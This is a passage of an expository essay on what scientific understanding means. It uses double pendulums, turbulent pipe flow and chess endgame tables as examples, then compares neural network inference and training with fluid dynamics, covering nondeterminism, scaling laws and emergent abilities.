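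Aaronson does not claim to have solved the problem. One of the objections he raises to his own account is that any question belongs to many families. Deciding whether a large number is prime is hard for a person, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in a zero can see at once that it isn't prime. A person therefore needs both a fast procedure and the ability to recognise that the question is of a kind the procedure can answer. Chess players use this ability when they see that a rook has cut off the enemy king.

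The other objection concerns problems of a fixed size, such as ordinary chess. The work needed to play perfectly provably grows exponentially with the size of the board, but on the ordinary board it is something like 10⁶⁰ steps, which is formally a constant. Complexity theory alone therefore cannot explain why someone who knows the rules does not also know how to play perfectly.

Knowing a system's rules is part of understanding it. Without them, we are like Ptolemy, who could predict the positions of the planets but didn't know the laws governing their motion. But we know the rules of every fully specified system by definition, so knowing them cannot separate the systems we understand from the ones we don't.

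### Dirac's test

Richard Feynman warned students in a lecture that knowing the equations of physics inside out as mathematics does not mean knowing physics inside out. He offered a better test from Paul Dirac, who said he understood an equation if he could work out what its solutions were like without solving it. The blog *physics by seat of pants* (2009) reproduces the passage. Today in Science History quotes a slightly different wording from a book by Frank Wilczek and Betsy Devine, in which Dirac wants to "predict the properties of its solutions". Feynman added that this kind of understanding is imprecise and unmathematical, but that a physicist cannot do without it. In another passage, quoted in TeachThought's *Richard Feynman On Knowing Versus Understanding*, he called the philosophies behind physical theories "tricky ways to compute consequences quickly".

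The double pendulum passes this test better than one might expect, given that forecasts of its motion fail within seconds. Take two light rods of length ℓ with an equal weight of mass m at the end of each, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles of the upper and lower rods from the vertical. The energy due to height is

V = −m g ℓ (2 cos θ₁ + cos θ₂)

where g is the strength of gravity. The 2 is there because swinging the upper rod lifts both weights. For the lower rod to go over the top, it has to point straight up at some moment, so that cos θ₂ is −1. Even if the upper rod hangs straight down at that moment, V is then −mgℓ. Suppose someone holds both rods at 60 degrees and lets go. Each cosine is one half, so the pendulum starts with an energy of −1.5 mgℓ. It can't gain energy, so neither rod will ever go over the top, however long the pendulum swings and however irregular its motion becomes. (The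 upper rod would need even more energy than the lower one.) If the two rods start in a straight line, this holds for any angle up to about 70.5 degrees.

This short argument covers every later moment, while a simulation covers only the period it simulates. Aaronson has a similar example from logic. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. But a standard solving program, given the problem as a logical formula, tries one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Both the pigeon argument and the energy argument rule out a huge number of cases at once. The energy argument wouldn't help predict where the pendulum will be in ten seconds, but Dirac asked only for the character of the solutions.

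It is less clear that people pass this test for turbulent flow. An engineer who learns that the Reynolds number in a pipe is 10,000 can immediately predict that the flow will be turbulent and that eddies will mix fast and slow water across most of the pipe, so the speed will change steeply near the wall. A steeper change means more friction, so the pressure will drop faster than in smooth flow. The engineer gets these qualitative features right without solving the equations. But people did not discover them by looking at the equations. In a passage collected by Quotewise, Feynman says that experiments supplied the concepts for talking about flowing water, such as turbulent wakes and boundary layers (the thin layers where a fluid slows near a surface). He says that where physicists have similar equations but cannot experiment, they look for new features in a "primitive, halting, and confused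 way".

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks turned Dirac's remark into a general account of scientific understanding. The central idea of their 2003 paper, *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (published in a journal in 2005), is that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the context and can change with time. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the criterion from de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation. De Regt treats this as sufficient but allows that a theory could be intelligible in other ways. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and does not contradict itself.

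On de Regt's account, the engineer probably understands turbulent pipe flow to some degree, even though the concepts came from experiment, because a theory can take more than one form. Some people think in pictures, others in causes or abstract principles, and de Regt argues from examples in the history of physics that no one of these approaches has worked in every period.

Two people can therefore have the same equations and the same evidence, yet only one of them understands the flow, because the other lacks the skill. Many philosophers dislike this conclusion. *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009) attributes the opposing, objectivist view to Carl Hempel and J. D. Trout. For an objectivist, a good explanation depends on how the theory relates to the facts, and a scientist's skill or sense of comprehension contributes nothing to it. De Regt replies that skill matters because scientists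 have to construct explanations, and they can't do so with a theory they can't use. In *Scientific understanding*, he goes as far as to identify understanding with a skill instead of with knowledge, which allows idealised or even fictional models to provide it.

I see no contradiction in letting understanding depend on the person, 

a defender of de Regt might say, any more than in letting a book be readable to one person and not to another. That seems fair. It does mean that the question whether "we" understand turbulence is incomplete until someone says who is meant, but one can always ask about the most skilled people alive. In Stiller's ending, even they fail.

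A more serious danger is that skilled people can be confidently wrong. Chess experts judged at a glance, without calculating, that the knight would hold out against two bishops, and they were wrong. De Regt's other conditions exclude this case, because an explanation has to agree with the facts, but until 1983 nobody could have told the experts' judgement from understanding. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related worry, that just-so stories (explanations made up to fit what has already happened) might meet all of de Regt's conditions.

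Khalifa holds in *EMU Defended* that scientific understanding needs no theory of its own, because philosophers' work on how people know explanations already covers whatever matters about it. If so, the engineer's skill matters only as a sign that the engineer knows why the pressure drops.

### What-if questions

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock proposed a test in 2003 that depends less on the scientist. In *Explanatory Generalizations*, they argued that a generalisation explains an outcome if it shows how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. The generalisation must still hold when someone intervenes to change those conditions, and the explanation is deeper if it holds under a wider range of changes.

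For the double pendulum, some of these questions have exact answers that need no simulation. If the rods were four times as long and started from rest at the same angles, the same motion would take twice as long, because every time in the problem is proportional to √(ℓ/g). On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the motion would take about 2.45 times as long, and so would the time before a forecast fails. Doubling both weights would not change the motion. But no general rule gives the pendulum's position after ten seconds if it had started a tenth of a degree higher.

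The formula that Blasius fitted to measurements can also be used to answer some what-if questions about the pipe. The pressure drop in the formula is proportional to the speed to the power 1.75, so doubling the speed multiplies the drop by about 3.4. In smooth flow, the drop would only double. In a pipe twice as wide, with the water moving at the same speed, the drop would be about 0.42 times as large. Woodward and Hitchcock would count this as explanatory to some degree, although nobody derived the formula from the Navier–Stokes equations. But the explanation is shallow, because the formula fails if the pipe has rough walls or the Reynolds number is much above 100,000. It also doesn't predict that dissolving a few dozen parts per million of a long-chain polymer in the water can cut the friction by more than half.

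The endgame table is a problem for this standard because anyone can use it to answer what-if questions perfectly. To find out whether White would still win if the black knight stood one square to the left, one looks up the new position. If getting correct answers were enough for understanding, anyone with the table would understand Stiller's ending better than any grandmaster without it.

Alison Hills's account in *Understanding Why* (2016) helps to explain what is missing. She thinks that someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and work out what would be true in similar cases and why. The person must have these abilities themselves. A player who reads moves from the table can't do any of this, and would be lost without access to it. Even with the table, the player gets each answer separately. The player may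 learn that moving the knight one square turns a win into a draw and that moving the king instead does not, but nothing in the table connects the two results.

John Searle argued that a computer program could hold a convincing conversation without understanding a word. According to Aaronson, Searle's critics replied that the argument was persuasive only because it encouraged people to picture something very simple, such as a giant table with a reply for every possible conversation history. They said such a table might well understand nothing, but it also could not fit inside the observable universe. A program small and fast enough to exist, they argued, would need to represent concepts and reason, which would make it much less obvious that it lacked understanding. Aaronson finds this interesting but takes no position on whether efficiency could make the difference between having a mind and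 not having one.

Endgame tables, which are real lookup tables, show that correct answers to every question of a certain kind can be available without anyone or anything having a reason for them. Searle's critics connected understanding with compactness, an idea that can apply to people too.

### Descriptions shorter than the behaviour

Daniel Wilkenfeld developed this idea in *Understanding as compression* (2019). Roughly, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. For example, the rectangle method for a king and rook takes a few sentences to state, and a player who has learned it can win from tens of thousands of positions without remembering each one.

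Taken too simply, though, this standard becomes the same as the first one. The Navier–Stokes equations take up two lines, while a full record of a turbulent flow would fill a warehouse of disks. The rules of chess and the program that builds an endgame table fit on a few pages, while the table takes up terabytes. In the computer science sense, the equations and the program are already excellent compressions, and so are the rules of almost any fully specified system with complicated behaviour. But unpacking them takes too much work. Wilkenfeld wants a description that a person can use to generate information, and people can't do a supercomputer's calculations in their heads. Adding Aaronson's condition that the answers must come in a reasonable time helps, because the description then has to be both short and quick to use.

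A result from the theory of machine learning shows why short descriptions are worth having. Aaronson presents a theorem that goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Suppose that some unknown rule sorts chess positions into wins and non-wins, and that it belongs to a known set of H possible rules. A learner sees m positions picked at random, with the correct answers, and finds a rule in the set that fits them all. If

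m = (1/ε) · ln(H/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's rule will be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all positions, including those the learner has never seen.

Suppose an ending has a million positions, and a learner must reach 99 percent accuracy with a one in a thousand chance of failure. If the rule can be written in 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and the formula gives about 70,000 positions. If the learner allows any table with a separate answer for each position, there are 2 to the power of a million candidates, and the formula gives 69 million positions, far more than the ending contains. A learner can therefore trust a short rule well beyond the examples, but a table gives it no grounds for predicting positions that aren't in it. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the short rule, and it assumes that future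 positions come from the same source as past ones.

The energy argument for the pendulum is a short description of this useful kind, although it leaves out almost everything about the pendulum's path. Blasius's formula is another, for flow in a pipe. Near the onset of turbulence, that flow can also be usefully described as a row of puffs that die or split. All of these descriptions are coarse-grained, as is the rectangle method, which can be used to win at chess without finding the quickest mate.

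No one has a comparable description of Stiller's ending, but nobody has proved that the ending has no simple strategy. The 243 moves may be as complicated as they look. Aaronson quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who suspected that many statements may have no representation more concise than "a huge, analog brain state". But there may also be a pattern that no one has noticed yet, since the history of Langton's ant and its road shows how easily a pattern can stay hidden until someone finds it by chance.

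### Calculations too long to follow

Another obstacle is what Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for trusting or using its result. It is essentially opaque if the person, being human, could never know them all. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation the way a mathematician usually can with a proof on paper.

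The three cases differ enormously in how long a person would need to work through them. Simulating ten seconds of a double pendulum might take a million arithmetical operations, which a person could check in about twelve days at one per second. Simulating a single turnover of the largest eddies in the kitchen pipe takes at least 10¹² updates of grid points, which would take more than 30,000 years to check at the same pace. Reading through the seven-piece endgame tables would take about 13 million years.

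It is unclear how far even the pendulum simulation can be trusted. Computers usually store numbers to about sixteen digits, and in a chaotic system the rounding errors grow like any others. At the rate of error growth assumed earlier for the pendulum, the computed path would diverge from the true one after about seven seconds. Sanjuán describes a partial remedy called shadowing. In some chaotic systems, a true path with a slightly different start stays close to the computed one for a long time, so the simulation shows something the system could do. In others, including many with a large number of variables, shadowing soon fails, and the computed path may not resemble any true path.

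Opacity, or being unable to follow every step, is a good reason to be careful about trusting a result, but following every step is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. Nobody has followed the molecules in a bicycle pump, yet people understand why the air pushes back harder when they compress it. But a patient chess player can check a 31-move win against every possible defence and still have no idea why the winning side had to begin with an odd-looking retreat.

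Johannes Lenhard argued that people can get a kind of understanding from simulations that stay opaque. His example, in *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2006), is a simulation by the physicist Uzi Landman and colleagues, in which a nickel tip touched a gold surface and then pulled away. A thin wire of gold atoms stretched out between them, which surprised Landman, and experiments confirmed the result. The researchers knew the forces between the atoms but could not have predicted the wire by looking at the equations. Lenhard argued that scientists get a feeling for how a model behaves, and learn to control the phenomenon, by varying the simulation and watching pictures of the results. He called this a pragmatic kind of understanding, suited to finding rules for design.

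Jaakko Kuorikoski was more suspicious. In *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding*, he complained that people confuse understanding with the feeling of it, and that discussions of simulation are especially prone to this. The feeling is a poor guide to how much someone understands. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain step by step how these worked. A colourful film of swirling water may give the same false confidence to someone who could not say how the water would move in a wider pipe. Kuorikoski wanted to judge understanding by explicit tests of whether people can tell what makes a difference to the outcome. De Regt's account also separates understanding from the feeling of something clicking in one's mind, according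 to a summary by Brain Inspired, a podcast about neuroscience and AI.

The two positions are closer than they look. Lenhard's researchers pass Kuorikoski's test if they can say, without rerunning the program, what will happen when they pull the tip away faster. The same test applies to much larger models. Sanjuán quotes the atmospheric physicist Shaun Lovejoy, who complained that weather and climate models, built by teams over generations, had become black boxes that produced answers without understanding. Whether he is right about a particular group of scientists depends on what they can work out without running the model.

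### Verdicts on the three cases

The table below gives the verdicts for people who have the relevant training. Computers have completely solved the chess endings but not the pendulum or the pipe, yet the verdicts are worst for endings like Stiller's. So computing everything is not sufficient for understanding. It isn't always necessary either, since a few lines of algebra give the limit on how high the pendulum can swing.

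| Standard | Double pendulum | Turbulent flow in a pipe | Solved chess endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowing the rules** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Seeing the consequences without solving** | Partly: which motions are impossible, but not the path | Partly: the general character of the flow, learned mostly from experiments | Yes for a rook against a bare king; no for Stiller's ending |
| **Answering what-if questions** | Yes for changes in length, weight or gravity; no for the later path after a small change in the start | Yes for speed and width, within the range of the fitted formula | Always with the table; without it, only in the easy endings |
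| **Having a short description that is quick to use** | Partly: the energy limit and the scaling rule | Partly: the fitted formula, and puffs near the onset of turbulence | Yes for a rook against a bare king; none known for Stiller's ending |

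## How far neural networks resemble fluids

People who compare neural networks with fluids may be thinking of a finished network answering a prompt, with numbers passing through its layers as water passes down a river. Or they may be thinking of training, in which gradient descent moves billions of weights step by step to their final values. The comparison works much better for training, mainly because training takes a lot of computation and answering a prompt takes little.

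### What one answer costs

One resemblance is that a forward pass, like the Navier–Stokes equations, has a nonlinear part. If a network only multiplied and added, its layers would be equivalent to a single layer, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6. Replacing negative results with zero between the layers prevents this. The philosopher Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that this nonlinearity also lets a network learn complicated patterns.

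The amount of computation required is very different, though. In a dense network, which uses all its weights for every token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A network with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A modern AI chip can do roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ of these a second, so the arithmetic takes less than a thousandth of a second. Fetching the weights from memory usually takes longer, but one token still takes well under a second.

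Anyone who has the weights can find out what the network will do with a particular prompt by running it. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Spalart estimates that simulating the airflow around an airliner would take 10¹⁶ grid points and 50 million time steps, or 5 × 10²³ grid-point updates. Even if each update took only one operation, the simulation would take 2.5 billion times as many operations as the answer.

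### 10¹⁰⁰ prompts

Nobody can run the network on every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵ choices for each position, so the number of possible prompts of 20 tokens is

(10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

Processing one 20-token prompt takes 20 × 2 × 10¹¹ operations, or 8 milliseconds on the chip above. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom were such a chip and had been running since the Big Bang, together they would have processed about half of all possible 20-token prompts. Processing all 21-token prompts would take 100,000 times as long.

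Most of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish doesn't help much. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each of the 20 positions, 10²⁰ prompts would remain, and a million chips would need about 25,000 years to run them all. Real prompts are often thousands of tokens long.

Developers therefore test a sample. If a network misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. A service that answers a billion similar prompts a day would misbehave about a thousand times daily.

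Fluids also have far more possible starting states than anyone could simulate, but engineers can use the Reynolds number to treat many flows as one. They can also test a wing at a few speeds and estimate the drag at speeds in between. Nobody has found a number that groups prompts this way, and adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse the correct answer. To rule out a behaviour for all prompts, people would need a general argument like the one about the double pendulum's energy.

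### 200 gigabytes of rules

The Navier–Stokes equations fit on two lines, and changing the density and viscosity adapts them to water, air or oil. The code that describes a neural network's layers is also short, but what the network does depends on its weights as well. A network with 100 billion weights needs 200 gigabytes to store them at two bytes each, or 20 million pages to print them at 5,000 to a page.

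A flow, like a network, depends on more than its equations. The shape of an airliner can fill a large file, and a network's weights could reasonably be compared to the shape of an extremely complicated pipe. But engineers chose the airliner's shape and can say what each flap is for, while nobody chose the weights. What people learn about the fluid equations also remains useful for the next aeroplane, whereas findings about one network's weights may not hold after its developer trains a new version.

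Knowing the rules was the easiest standard of understanding to meet for the pendulum, the pipe and the chess endings. It is less clear that anyone meets that standard for a neural network, because people have the rules as a file too long to read in a lifetime.

### One question, 80 answers

A network is fully specified only if the same weights and the same prompt always give the same answer. Havlík says this is true, in theory, for a trained network with fixed weights. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, which ought to remove the randomness.

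In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this by sending the same request for information about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to an open model with 235 billion weights. They got 80 different answers. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where most began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and a few as New York City.

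The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps about sixteen digits loses 0.1 when it adds it to 10²⁰, so the order of the operations matters:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab argues that a typical forward pass usually contains no additions whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first (quoted in Willison, 2025). The lab therefore rejects the explanation many engineers believed, that the order of additions varies because parts of a chip work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, as the main cause.

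The order of the additions depends on other people's requests. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. The software may split up a long sum differently for different batch sizes. It might add four numbers as (a + b) + (c + d) in one batch and as ((a + b) + c) + d in another. The results differ in their last digits. This normally doesn't change which token the program picks, but it can when two tokens have almost the same score. The network then continues a different text, and the answers can drift further apart.

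The lab rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical, but the software ran more slowly. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) puts the lab's slowdown at 61.5 percent and reports that LMSYS's own version of the fix reduced it to about 34 percent on average.

A neural network is deterministic only if the order of its arithmetic is fixed. Without that, a busy commercial service may answer the same prompt differently, even with the same weights and at temperature zero. Fixing the order removes this variation but can slow the service. Molecular motion similarly disturbs the smallest eddies in a fluid, but no one can turn it off. A small error in a double pendulum grows steadily from the start, while one in a chatbot may have no visible effect until two tokens are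 almost equally likely to come next.

### Training as the flow

Training is much more like turbulence. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that the "equations of motion" of training are in plain view. The layers, the data, the measure of error and the rule for updating the weights are all written down, and researchers can record every weight at every step. The paper attributes the lack of a theory to complexity rather than opacity, because billions of weights affect one another nonlinearly. Turbulence is hard to explain for nearly the same reason, since its many eddies also interact nonlinearly.

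Training also takes enough computation for the comparison. It requires about 6 operations per weight per token, the figure that Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use in *Small-Scale Experiments*. About two of them are for the forward pass, and the rest are for working out how to change the weights. Training 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens requires 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the chip above 76 years.

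| Calculation | Operations, roughly |
|---|---|
| One token from a network with 100 billion weights | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| An answer of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Training the network on 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Flow around an airliner, if each grid-point update takes 1,000 operations | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Running the network on every 20-token prompt | 4 × 10¹¹² |

Companies can afford to train such a network, but not hundreds of times to see how the results vary. The variation matters because training is very sensitive to its starting point. Havlík cites a 2021 study by Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen, who found that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have the same effect as replacing all of them with new random ones. Havlík compares this with Lorenz's discovery about the weather. However, networks trained from different random starts usually reach about the same average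 error, much as two turbulent flows in the same pipe have the same pressure drop.

### A law for the average error

Developers measure the average error, or loss, on text the network has not seen. For each token, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these numbers. A loss of 2.1 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.1), or about 12 percent.

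The loss falls smoothly as networks and their training data grow, according to a formula called a scaling law:

loss = L₀ + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

p is the number of weights and d the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and tokens, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find A, B, L₀ and the exponents a and b by fitting the formula to measurements.

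Suppose that for some network L₀ is 1.7, both exponents are 0.3, and the other two terms are each 0.2, so its loss is 2.1. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, using ten times as many weights and ten times as much data would halve both terms and lower the loss to 1.9. The typical probability would rise from 12 to 15 percent, but training would take a hundred times as much computation.

A developer can fit the formula to small networks and use it to forecast the loss of a large one before paying to train it. These forecasts need care, because the two most influential studies of scaling laws contradicted each other, as Lourie and colleagues note. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of training data, and developers who followed this advice trained their networks on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should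 grow at the same rate.

Lourie and colleagues argue that small networks can be used for such forecasts, and that other researchers found them too unreliable because the networks were poorly tuned. Tuning means finding good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the size of each step in gradient descent. The team fitted the law to networks with between 4 and 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million. No law was visible when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but it appeared with 64 and was accurate with 256. The law describes the best-tuned networks, and small networks are harder to tune. About 8 percent of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fit grow when researchers extrapolate to much larger networks.

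### Abilities that arrive at random

People usually want to know whether a network will be able to add large numbers or answer questions about law, and its loss isn't enough to tell them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39 percent) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On others, performance jumped suddenly, moved up and down, got worse in networks with lower loss, or showed no trend.

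The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, performance went up and down in one group's networks and followed a clean trend in another's, though the second group used a slightly different version of the test. Lourie and colleagues studied data from only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods might make forecasts more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which shares two authors with that study, still describes the results of this kind of forecast as mixed.

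Some sudden jumps in a network's test results come from how people score the test. If a network gets each digit of a 40-digit sum right 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole sum right 1.5 percent of the time. Raising its accuracy per digit to 99 percent raises that figure to 67 percent. Counting only perfect answers therefore makes a steady improvement look like a sudden new ability.

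Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed that this can't explain every jump. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Networks with the same size and training data, differing only in their random starting conditions, fell into two groups. One had mostly learned to handle the longer numbers and the other had mostly failed. The two groups remained even when they used a measure of error with no cut-off. As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Anyone who trained only one network of each size could have seen a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on luck.

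The timing is random too. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied saved copies from the training of language models with 14 to 410 million weights, with ten random starts for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, though at different points in training. Each model that succeeded did so abruptly, when it learned which earlier tokens to use. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version could do most of the task.

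The chance that a neural network learns an ability can depend smoothly on its size, even if nobody can say whether a particular network will learn it. Puffs of turbulence in a pipe are similar, in that their average lifetime is predictable but the lifetime of any single puff is not. Physicists could create as many puffs as they needed. Researchers can train hundreds of tiny networks, but they cannot afford to train hundreds of very large ones, so nobody knows how much of this randomness remains at the largest sizes.

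The loss may still be more informative than these results suggest. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that networks trained on the same data to the same loss have roughly the same abilities, whatever their size or design. This seems to conflict with the result that networks of identical design can differ in ability through luck alone. Most likely, the finding holds for scores averaged over many questions, while luck affects single skills that a network is only just able to learn. Even so, people can't tell in advance from the loss what the abilities will be. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that the further training used to turn a language model into a chatbot can greatly change its performance on tasks.

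*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to use a neural network instead of a formula to forecast performance on tasks. Like the networks that forecast the weather, this network may give better predictions but no explanation of why they are right.

### What turbulence has that training lacks

Scaling laws and Kolmogorov's laws are both power laws, and both describe averages that stay regular while the details change from one run to the next. Kolmogorov's exponent of −5/3 comes from matching units, but that method can't give the exponents of scaling laws, because weights and tokens are counts and have no units. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can reliably predict these exponents in realistic cases, and the measured values don't look like simple fractions. They appear to depend on the training data, and perhaps also on the network's design and the training method.

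Scaling laws are therefore closer to the formula that Blasius fitted to measurements of pipe flow. But the theory of turbulence also relies on fitted numbers for rare, violent events.

A more practical difference is how useful the averages are. An engineer wants the average drag on a wing, which a brief, violent swirl the size of a grain of sand hardly affects. Someone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice may care most about the one answer in a million that is dangerous, and that answer has almost no effect on the average loss.

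A single part can also matter more in a network than in a fluid. Removing one molecule from a gas makes no measurable difference to its pressure. In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues set a single weight to zero in a language model with about seven billion weights, and the model could no longer produce sensible text. Most weights are far less important, but a theory based on averages has to allow for the few that matter this much.

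### Networks known in every detail

The neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli (2015) raised many of these issues before chatbots existed, in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*. They asked what would count as understanding a brain, and wrote that if running a perfect simulation were the only way to predict behaviour, they would be reluctant to say they understood how the brain produces it. They used Dirac's test, which they credited to Feynman, as a benchmark, and thought that people understand parts of fluid mechanics in this sense.

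Gao and Ganguli imagined that neuroscientists could measure everything in a brain. Researchers already have this kind of access to artificial networks. They know every connection, what every artificial neuron does, the learning rule and every training example, and they can do almost any experiment. Yet Gao and Ganguli said that "a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us".

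People can already make three kinds of general statement about neural networks without simulating one: how the complexity of what a network can compute grows with its number of layers, how its weights come to reflect statistical patterns in the data, and what kinds of regions in the loss surface slow down gradient descent.

A simple rule illustrates the statement about layers. It doubles a number x between 0 and 1 if x is below one half, and otherwise gives 2 − 2x. Its graph has two straight pieces, one rising and one falling, and a layer of two artificial neurons can compute it. Each further layer applies the rule again, which folds every piece in two and so doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in all, give 2¹⁰, or 1,024 pieces. A network with only one such layer gets at most one extra piece from each neuron, so it would need 1,023 neurons to draw the same graph. This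 limit applies to every such single-layer network, and we can know that without running one.

Gradient descent is said to slow down mostly at saddle points, where the loss surface is level but curves down in some directions, rather than at local minima, where there is no way down. A rough argument makes this plausible. If each of 100 directions at a level point were equally likely to curve up or down, all of them would curve up only about once in 10³⁰ cases. Real directions aren't independent, so this is only a guide.

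These statements pass Dirac's test for networks in general, but they don't let us predict how a particular network will answer a question about bees. Gao and Ganguli described the theory of such networks as still in its infancy.

### A mechanics of learning

Eleven years later, Simon and colleagues argue that a theory called learning mechanics is taking shape. Like most theories in physics, it deals with averages and simplified cases instead of following every part. One such case removes the nonlinear step between layers, which leaves equations that people can sometimes solve by hand.

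The smallest example has only two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by both. It has to learn to multiply by some target number s. If the two weights start out equal and gradient descent takes very small steps, their product u changes as

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t is the number of steps times their size. When u is tiny it hardly grows, and when it gets close to s it stops. If u starts at one millionth and s is 1, u needs a time of about 5.8 to reach a tenth of the target, but only another 2.2 to reach nine tenths. An observer would see a long wait and then a sudden improvement, though nothing in the rule is sudden. If s is 10, u gets halfway to its target at a time of 0.8 instead of 6.9, so the network learns strong patterns well before weak ones.

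Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that some much larger networks of this kind break up into many independent copies of this problem. Networks with the nonlinear step also often learn simple things first. But without that step, a network can only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers and add them, so the solved case leaves out most of what makes networks useful.

Researchers can also partly explain the path that training takes. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature S, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηS, where η is the step size. If η is 0.01 and S is 190, each step overshoots the bottom but ends 10 percent closer to it. If S is 210, each step ends 10 percent further away. The threshold between getting closer and moving away is S = 2/η, which is 200 in this example. In many real networks, when each step uses all the training data, the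 steepest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stays, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues compare the study of hyperparameters with the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether a flow will be turbulent without calculating the path of any eddy. Under one rule, doubling both the step size and the number of examples per step, while halving the number of steps, leaves training nearly unchanged. Another method adjusts a network's settings to its width, so developers can find a good step size on a narrow network and use it on a much wider one. This is perhaps the field's closest equivalent to testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel. The method saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't predict what the wide network will learn to do.

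The team admits that a first-principles theory of large language models is a long way off. They list ten open problems, including the exponents of scaling laws, and expect progress over the next decade. They also say learning mechanics will be too low-level to explain by itself what the numbers inside a network mean.

The essay *Interpretability through two lenses*, which also favours a physics-style approach, expresses hope for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. A reader replied that safety failures are often narrow and local. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a chatbot to break its rules, the reader argued, a theory that averages over millions of weights will miss it. That objection seems right about such failures, but it isn't a reason to avoid using the averages to plan training. Simon and colleagues don't expect learning mechanics to deal with them alone,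 and look to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the procedures a particular network carries out.

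## The dispute over whether neural networks are understood

In May, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argued in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that experts already understand neural networks, and that people who deny this are making an ordinary machine seem mysterious. Alon Zakai, a Google software engineer who has a doctorate in neural computation and blogs as kripken, replied in June. He thinks people know what a network is for and what arithmetic it does, but not which procedure the arithmetic carries out. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "understand" and partly about what networks do.

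### Three things that engineers know

Guest and colleagues object to extending mysterianism, the view that people cannot understand the human mind, to machines that people made. They argue that engineers know a network's structure because they designed and built it, and that engineers also know its purpose and the mathematical function it has to approximate. That function maps inputs to target outputs, such as photographs to the labels a person would give them.

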